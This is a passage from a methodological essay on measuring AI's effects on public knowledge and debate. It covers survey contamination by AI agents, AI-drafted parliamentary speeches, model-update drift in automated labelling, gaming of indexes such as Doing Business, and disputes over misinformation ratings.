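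The placebo estimates for advice communities averaged about zero but ranged from roughly −12% to +10%, so the limit of 3.4% probably makes the result look more precise than it is. A large decline still seems unlikely.

AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human-written ones. Using detectors, Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that by 2024–25 the share of AI-written posts had risen two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Hiding the 8.3% decline that an earlier study had reported for Reddit would have taken a difference of about five points. The estimates make this explanation unlikely, but they don't rule it out because some of their intervals extend past five points.

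The findings for Stack Overflow and Reddit may both be right. ChatGPT was good at programming early on, and many people visit Stack Overflow just to get code that works. Another study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found no decline in Reddit's software developer communities, so the kind of site may matter as well as the subject. Stack Overflow is therefore a poor measure of how much people share knowledge online in general.

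The evidence from Wikipedia is mixed. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles similar to what ChatGPT would write with articles that were less similar. After ChatGPT's release, views of the similar articles fell significantly more, but there was little difference in how often people edited the two groups. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a decline in reading than in writing, although Acemoglu and colleagues cite both declines in support of their theory of knowledge collapse.

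*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared Wikipedia visitor numbers in languages where ChatGPT was available and languages where it wasn't. The numbers changed significantly in four languages with access, including English and Arabic, but also in Russian and Uzbek, which had none. Someone who looked only at English might have credited ChatGPT with a change that had other causes.

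### Why individual effects don't add up

Even a perfect experiment on individuals may mismeasure AI's effect on a society, partly because people share what they learn. Suppose chatbots raise their users' score on a quiz about the town's water from 60% to 66%, and the users tell their friends enough to raise the friends' score from 60% to 63%. An experiment that compares users with their friends would show a benefit of three points instead of six, and would miss the friends' gain.

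Parikh and colleagues call this interference and note that algorithms can also cause it. If many people click on AI-written articles, a platform may start showing such articles to everyone.

Publishers also adapt. An experiment with a few hundred residents won't affect the local newspaper's income, but if the whole town gets its news from chatbots, the newspaper may close. Suppose the quiz scores would then look like this:

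| | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper open | 60% | 64% |
| Newspaper closed | 54% | 58% |

An experiment run either before or after the closure would show that chatbots raise scores by four points. But if chatbots caused the closure, their overall effect was to lower the town's score from 60% to 58%, even though residents still score higher with a chatbot than without one.

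In the *Washington Post* experiment, readers searched 29% more often when they saw AI answers, and all of those searches stayed on the newspaper's own site. Lee and colleagues point out that a service such as Google or Perplexity, which draws on many publishers, might keep the extra searches for itself. If publishers then earned less and did less reporting, readers might eventually have less to find. The experiment couldn't show this because it covered only one newspaper for 38 days.

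### Errors that return through training

A further complication is that developers train AI models partly on what people write, including what people learned from earlier models. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, present a theoretical model of this loop. In each period, people get a share *a* of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Errors from other people are multiplied by *s* as they spread, which is greater than 1 if sharing amplifies them. Filters remove a share *f* of AI's errors before they reach anyone, and people then catch or forget a share *d* of all errors:

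> society's next error = (1 − d) × [(1 − a) × s × society's error + a × (1 − f) × AI's error]

Developers retrain the AI on a mixture of old data, with weight *g*, and new writing from society:

> AI's next error = g × AI's error + (1 − g) × society's error

Errors keep growing if

> (1 − d) × [(1 − a) × s + a × (1 − f)] > 1

Suppose people catch 10% of errors, sharing multiplies errors by 1.2, and 20% of information comes from AI without a filter. Errors then change by a factor of 0.9 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2), or 1.044, so they grow. Filtering out about a quarter of AI's errors would stop the growth.

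Bos and Bosi warn of "informational collapse", but in their formula the result can exceed 1 only in a society where errors would also grow without AI. In this example, the result without any AI would be 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, so errors would have grown even faster. AI slows the growth in such a society because, unlike people, it doesn't amplify errors before passing them on. However, the feedback loop makes AI more dangerous than it would be if its error stayed constant. Even in a stable society, AI that keeps adding new errors can leave people permanently less accurate.

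This model is theoretical, and its equations are an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show when errors start to grow but not what a collapse would look like. The numbers in the example are invented, and estimating them for a real society would be difficult. The model is most useful for deciding what to measure, especially how often people catch errors and how much sharing amplifies them.

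### Attributing a national change to AI

Suppose the national score on a yearly knowledge quiz falls from 60% to 56% between 2026 and 2030. To attribute some of the decline to AI, researchers would need:

- quiz results from before 2026, collected in the same way
- measures of personal and ambient exposure for each region
- regions where exposure grew at different times or speeds, and a check that they weren't already drifting apart
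- a record of other changes in those regions, such as newspaper closures and school reforms
- evidence of the steps in between, for instance that people who started using chatbots stopped reading local news

Suppose a country's score fell by four points while its AI use grew by 40 percentage points. Suppose also that a region's score fell by an extra half a point for every ten percentage points of extra growth in AI use. If this relationship is causal and holds at every level of use, AI accounts for two of the four points.

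But comparing regions can't detect effects that were the same in all of them. If AI led a national broadcaster to cut its reporting staff, people everywhere might lose a point, and the regional comparison would miss it. The true effect could also be smaller than two points if AI improved something nationwide, such as the accuracy of search results. A sound conclusion would give a range and state which effects it leaves out.

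Experiments that randomise whole towns come closer to measuring a social effect than experiments that randomise individuals, because they include what residents tell one another and some of local newspapers' responses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the unit of randomisation and the control of contamination between groups among the choices researchers should make explicitly.

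Anyone can already use a free chatbot, so an experiment across towns would have to offer something extra, such as a better model and training in how to use it. Researchers could offer this to 20% of adults in some towns and 80% in others. Comparing people who received no offer in the two groups of towns would show how much AI affects people through their neighbours.

Experiments that randomly assign whole towns need many towns. Suppose researchers survey 200 people in each of 40 towns, half of which get the offer, to find out whether residents know the result of the latest water test. If differences between towns account for 2% of the variation in knowledge, the 8,000 answers provide only about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. The experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points between the two groups. If each person had been randomly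 assigned separately, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of three points.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to large trials, and asks how researchers can make the results hold over time and in other settings. When an AI company pays for a trial of AI, independent researchers should choose the outcomes and publish their analysis plan before they see the data.

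Even a town experiment would miss effects on national media and on the data used to train models. The best evidence on national media would probably come from features that companies launch in some languages before others, since most newspapers and broadcasters work in one language. There would be few languages to compare, though, and placebo tests on earlier years would be essential.

Researchers are more likely to succeed if they start with narrower questions. Lai and colleagues suggest studying whether false information kept people from voting, rather than whether AI is harming democracy. After an election, researchers could survey people who had planned to vote but didn't, ask what information they had relied on, and check whether AI had produced it.

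## What could make the indicators less accurate over time?

An indicator that measures the right thing in 2026 may measure something else by 2030. AI systems may answer the surveys and write the speeches that researchers analyse, and the systems used for the analysis also change. Governments and companies adapt to what others publish about them. Some people may also reject the standard of truth behind a score.

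### Surveys that AI can answer

Researchers who run online surveys have long assumed that a coherent answer comes from a person. Westwood tested this assumption in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) with a program that takes surveys as an invented person. A language model received the person's age, education, income and home state, along with a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people.

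The program also gave plausible wrong answers. It named state capitals correctly 95.5% of the time in the role of someone with a postgraduate degree, but 30% in the role of someone who hadn't finished high school. It averaged about 75%. Suppose real people answer 60% of a knowledge quiz correctly, and programs that score 75% grow from none of the sample to a tenth of it. The national score would rise to 61.5% even if nobody had learned anything.

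Someone could deliberately manipulate a poll with few fake respondents. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

None of this shows how often people use such programs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a survey panel, where the company checks devices and compares behaviour over time. One of the critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

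Estimates of how many respondents are AI agents differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. It found signs of agents in 11–16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on each of the other platforms. Even the suspicious responses looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study, and that Westwood thinks the results can't be verified because outsiders can't use Prolific's detection tool.

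*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI agents, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people who took the tests in person failed them. If that error rate also applied online and the tests caught every agent, AI agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. But people who rush through online surveys for money may fail more often than people tested in person, so the high figures could include many careless humans.

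People who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem, though the best evidence suggests a small one so far. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. However, 68% of them had used it at least once, and the data didn't cover other chatbots.

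An error of this size would hardly affect a national average. It could matter more for questions that ask people to write down their reasons, since *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported AI use at nearly a third in text-heavy tasks. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, more than half of the affected submissions also included AI-supplied answers about personal matters such as attitudes and preferences. If many respondents used the same chatbot, a survey would exaggerate how alike people's thinking had become.

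Screening helps, but *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that no single method reliably removes bogus respondents. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley et al., 2026) suggests recruiting widely for a first study and inviting only the high-quality respondents to the main one. This would be risky for a national index because careful respondents may also be better informed than other people.

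A safer approach is to interview a smaller sample in person each year, with the same questions and no phones allowed. In-person interviews cost far more than online ones, so researchers could survey 10,000 people online and 1,000 in person. People may answer an interviewer differently, but if that difference is constant, a growing gap between the two samples would suggest that the online sample has become less reliable. With these sample sizes, the gap would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so this check would detect serious contamination but miss the 1.5-point error in the quiz example. Westwood thinks drawing respondents from a list of addresses would probably also keep out fake respondents. That costs less than sending interviewers, but people who answer at home could still ask a chatbot.

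### When AI drafts the speeches

Researchers who score public debate now face a similar problem. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pre-ChatGPT parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them, then applied it to British written statements and Swedish motions.

| Share of texts that the detector attributed to AI | Before ChatGPT | Latest period, to April 2026 |
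|---|---|---|
| UK statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| UK statements, text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Swedish motions, text as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |

The figures from before ChatGPT are almost certainly false positives, and the later figures are far higher. None of the texts included a disclosure of AI use. The exact trend is less certain because Suvanto and colleagues trained the detector on the output of recent models. The detector may have missed text from the cruder models of 2023, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

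*Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026) classified 8.4% of floor remarks in the US Congress as likely AI in 2025, and 12.2% in 2026 up to mid-August. Gillham runs the company that sells the detector, and the analysis includes no speeches from before ChatGPT, which would show how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found a broad change in the style of nearly 150,000 congressional press releases in 2025. The change is consistent with growing AI use, but new staff or a new political climate could also have caused it.

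The evidence on AI-written public comments is more mixed. According to a *Los Angeles Times* article that GovTech republished, an AI-powered platform generated more than 20,000 comments against a clean-air proposal in Southern California, but the platform's founder told Canary Media that this campaign did not use AI. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* checked 144 comments in two American telecommunications proceedings and found that 131 appeared to be written entirely by humans. Those proceedings mostly attracted companies and interest groups, which would have less use for large numbers of comments from fake citizens.

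Simple automation can already distort a public consultation. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes a 2023 British government consultation on smoking and vaping. Officials identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the remaining responses, four in five supported the restrictions. Anyone who had measured public opinion from the raw total would have wrongly concluded that most people opposed them. The study doesn't show that language models wrote the fake responses.

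AI drafting can raise scores based on people's writing even when their reasoning hasn't improved. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people write comments on policy documents with and without a language model. Raters gave the AI-assisted comments higher marks for quality, but the participants understood the policies no better.

Speeches written by chatbots could raise scores on the Discourse Quality Index without any improvement in how politicians make decisions. Suppose that, on the index's 0-to-3 scale for justification, speeches written by politicians' staff average 1.4 and a chatbot's speeches defending the same positions average 2.2. If the chatbot's share of speeches grows from 5% to 40%, the overall average rises from 1.44 to 1.72. This would happen even if the politicians made every decision as before and asked the chatbot for reasons afterwards.

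Uneven use of AI drafting would also distort comparisons between groups. Gillham's 2026 figures for the House are 19.3% for Republicans and 10.8% for Democrats. With the scores above, AI drafting at those rates would add about 0.15 to the Republican average and 0.09 to the Democratic one.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that AI editing made essays both more analytical and more emotional, so its effect on a score that compares evidence-based with intuition-based language is hard to predict. AI writing could also reduce variety. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on American regulations with real ones and found that the models mostly repeated the claims of government and industry, and rarely made the points that unions, advocates or individuals had made.

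Some people would count better-argued speeches as a gain. If good collective epistemics means public justification, voters benefit from clearer reasons no matter who drafted them, as long as politicians stand by those reasons and answer objections. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the text as evidence of how carefully anyone thought.

Researchers could score unscripted exchanges, such as committee questioning, separately from prepared speeches. If only the prepared speeches improve, drafting tools are a likely reason. However, there are fewer unscripted exchanges to score, and they are less typical of what the public hears.

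### Experts who ask a chatbot

Expert raters may also consult chatbots, especially about years or topics they know less well. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in surveys such as V-Dem's. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 machine learning conference, where AI had written or heavily edited an estimated 21% of the peer reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, which could explain part of the gap in scores.

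Chatbots could also make the experts who rate countries look more reliable than they are. Suppose each expert has a typical error of 1. The average of five independent ratings then has a typical error of 0.45. If three of the five copy the same chatbot, and it is as accurate as an expert, the typical error of the average rises to 0.66. But V-Dem's statistical model treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so it could rate those three as more reliable than the two who did their own research, give them more weight, and produce a narrower uncertainty interval.

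A survey could ask experts to report any use of AI and to name an event or document behind each important rating. But volunteers may not have time for this, and a chatbot could also suggest the document. Researchers could also ask the leading chatbots the survey questions every year and check whether the experts' ratings were moving towards the chatbots' answers. Such a shift would not prove that the experts were relying on chatbots, because both might be becoming more accurate.

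### When the scoring model changes

Language models are attractive for a yearly index because they can label far more text than people can. But when developers replace or update a model, the new version may label the same text more strictly or loosely. A team that switched models between years would record the difference as a change in society. The same would happen if it switched between language models that rate countries.

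Researchers can correct for this by having people check a small random sample. The method, prediction-powered inference, takes the machine's average over the whole set and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample:

> corrected average = machine's average over the whole set + average of (human label − machine label) in the checked sample

Suppose a model reads 10,000 news articles a year and labels each one 1 if it contains a false claim and 0 if it doesn't. People independently check 500 of them.

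| | 2026 | 2027, after a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, all 10,000 articles | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Machine, the 500 checked articles | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Humans, the same 500 articles | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| **Human minus machine** | −2.0 points | +3.0 points |
| **Corrected share** | 10.0% | 10.0% |

After correction, the figures show no change in false claims. The machine's uncorrected figures show a fall of almost half because the old version flagged too many articles and the new version flags too few.

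The team needs a new sample every year. If it had applied the 2026 correction of −2 points to the 2027 figure, it would have reported 5%, making the false decline from the previous year's 10% look even larger. The sample must also be random. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction removes the machine's bias because the checked sample and the whole set represent the same population. If people checked only articles from large newspapers, they would learn little about the machine's mistakes on articles from small ones. Unlike the correction for AI detectors in an earlier section, this one doesn't require separate estimates of how often the machine misses cases and how often it raises false alarms, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out.

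The more often the machine's labels disagree with people's, the less they improve the estimate. If the two disagreed on 34 of the 500 articles in 2026, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, only slightly smaller than the 2.7 points from the human labels alone. If they disagreed on only 10, the margin would be about 1.4 points. The team would have to check roughly 1,900 articles to get the same margin from human labels alone.

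Some methods can get more information from the same checks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a method that gives the machine's output less weight where it is unreliable. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities, instead of only its yes-or-no labels, can help in regression analyses.

Using AI labels without checking them can produce false findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested analyses that used uncorrected AI labels and found a 30–38% risk of detecting an effect that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. One correction method brought the risk down to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using those alone gave the best balance between false alarms and missed effects, so projects that can collect that many should consider whether they need AI labels.

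The other safeguard is to keep a copy of the 2026 model, so the team can label the 2027 articles with both versions and see how much the update changed the results. Companies can withdraw models that run on their own servers, so the team needs a model it can download and store, even if a better one is available online. An old model will misread new slang and events, so it can't replace the human checks. If one article takes 20 minutes, checking 500 a year takes about 170 hours, or twice that if a second person checks everything. Like expert raters, the checkers should relabel some old articles each year, in case their standards drift.

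### When people respond to the score

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The later, better-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

One proposed indicator of public justification was the share of government decisions for which officials publish their reasons and reply to the main objections. A ministry could have a chatbot write all the replies in an afternoon, which might raise its score from 40% to 100% without any official reading an objection. Similarly, a platform facing fines under EU law over its SIMODS results could suppress posts that match the project's search terms and leave other misinformation alone.

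But indexes can also change behaviour for the better. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue that "global performance indicators", which are public and regular ratings that compare countries, put pressure on governments through critics at home, outsiders such as investors, and officials' concern for their reputation. *Politics by Number* (2015) examines the US State Department's yearly report grading countries' efforts against human trafficking. Countries became more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and harsh grades increased the pressure.

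The World Bank's *Doing Business* index shows both kinds of response. It began in 2003 and eventually ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank asked lawyers, accountants and officials how long a standard, hypothetical firm, usually in the country's largest city, would take to register, get a building permit or pay its taxes.

In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that publishing the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking led states to change their regulations, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to improve their position. India's government set a target of reaching the top 50, and the country climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of its reforms simplified real procedures. However, the Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so officials had most to gain from reforms there. Researchers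 at the Center for Global Development also found that much of India's early rise came from changes in the Bank's method.

The official rules were also a poor guide to practice. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared *Doing Business* with surveys of firms and found little relationship between the time procedures should take under the rules and the time firms said they took. A country could therefore rise in the ranking by shortening a procedure on paper, even if most businesses waited as long as before.

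The World Bank discontinued its *Doing Business* index in September 2021 because of pressure on the staff who produced it. In 2017 a draft of the next edition put China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase with its member governments. According to the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, aides to the Bank's president and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the staff to find ways to improve China's position. The staff changed some of China's data, which raised its score by less than one point out of 100 and put it back at 78th. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in a later edition. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, and the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, kept her on.

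The people who produced the index worked for the Bank, which needed the goodwill of the countries it ranked and sold governments advice on reforms that could improve their scores. Because so many countries had similar scores, a tiny edit could move one by seven places, which made an edit tempting and easy to overlook. Reporting scores with margins of error instead of ranks would reduce this temptation.

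Tampering would be easier to catch if an index of collective epistemics published every rating, label and survey answer, with a dated record of each change and the reason for it. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores and question changes made shortly before publication. The World Bank's *Business Ready*, first published in 2024, releases much more of its underlying data than the index it replaced and adds surveys of firms.

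If a country has only five experts on censorship and their individual ratings are published, its government may be able to work out who gave the lowest one even without names, and some experts will refuse to take part. Publishing the questions also makes the index easier to game, because platforms and AI companies can prepare for them. The index's operators could keep some questions secret, replace a third of those each year and publish the ones they retire. Outsiders would then have to wait up to three years to check a result fully.

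### Who decides what is false?

Most measures of accuracy depend on someone's judgement about which claims are false or which sources are reliable. In the United States, organisations that make these judgements have become the subject of a political fight.

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. The next month the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demanded documents from the news-rating company NewsGuard during an inquiry into advertising boycotts. The commission later approved a merger of two large advertising companies on terms that, according to NewsGuard, prevent the merged company from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued the commission in February 2026. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the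 United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites for advertisers.

Critics say that ratings of news sites are biased. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has calculated that NewsGuard scores left-leaning outlets about 25 points out of 100 higher on average than right-leaning ones. When the Global Disinformation Index named the ten riskiest American news sites in 2022, nearly all were conservative or libertarian. Its definition of disinformation included divisive narratives as well as false statements, so a site could do badly without publishing anything untrue. Critics add that ratings can cost a publisher its advertising income, and that government funding of rating bodies makes this a form of state censorship. They also point out that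 raters make mistakes. NewsGuard later corrected some of its write-ups of websites that had discussed whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published criteria to every site, such as whether the site corrects its errors and discloses its owner. It asks publishers for comment before criticising them, and it gives many conservative outlets high scores. It also regards its ratings as opinions that advertisers are free to ignore. On that view, government pressure against the ratings would be the real censorship.

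A gap in average scores between groups of outlets doesn't show that the raters are biased, since one group may make more errors. In a 2024 *Nature* paper on a related question, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags linked to lower-quality news sites than users who had shared pro-Biden ones. The same was true when they replaced professional ratings with those of politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or of Republicans alone. This suggests that biased raters don't explain the whole gap, but it provides little evidence about whether NewsGuard treats any particular outlet fairly.

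Rival ratings of news sources and claims mostly agree. Hause Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings of news sites and found high agreement. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, their answers correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Among 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, a 2023 study found only one pair of conflicting verdicts after allowing for minor differences. An earlier comparison by Chloe Lim found much less agreement between PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* on statements that were neither clearly true nor clearly false.

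Professional raters may agree partly because they share assumptions, just as experts may agree because they share pessimism. Pennycook and Rand's result is stronger evidence because their participants had opposing politics. But much of the correlation they found comes from the difference in scores between established newspapers and hoax sites, so it is weak evidence about small changes in one newspaper's score.

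An index should therefore recruit raters of differing politics and publish each group's results. Suppose left-leaning raters judge 14% of widely shared claims false in 2026 and 17% in 2028, while right-leaning raters judge 9% and 12% of the same claims false. The groups disagree about the level but agree that it rose by three percentage points. If one group saw a rise and the other a fall, the publishers could show which claims caused the difference. Using two groups doubles the cost of labelling. If one group denies something for which the evidence is overwhelming, averaging the two groups' answers would also make the index less accurate, so it would be better to publish both and explain the evidence.

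A funder that can close an index or pressure its staff threatens the index even if its raters are politically mixed. The cancelled grants show the danger of depending on one government, and the dispute over Prolific's study shows how a company's money can weaken trust in a result that may well be right. An index of AI's effects should take no money from AI companies for its core work and should limit what any government contributes. If its running costs were like V-Dem's, about $1 million a year, donors would have to provide $25 million at the start for an endowment that spends 4% a year to cover them.

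The project may also lose access to data by being independent, since AI companies hold the best records of what people ask chatbots. A contract could guarantee access for several years whatever the results, but a company that expected bad results could refuse to sign.
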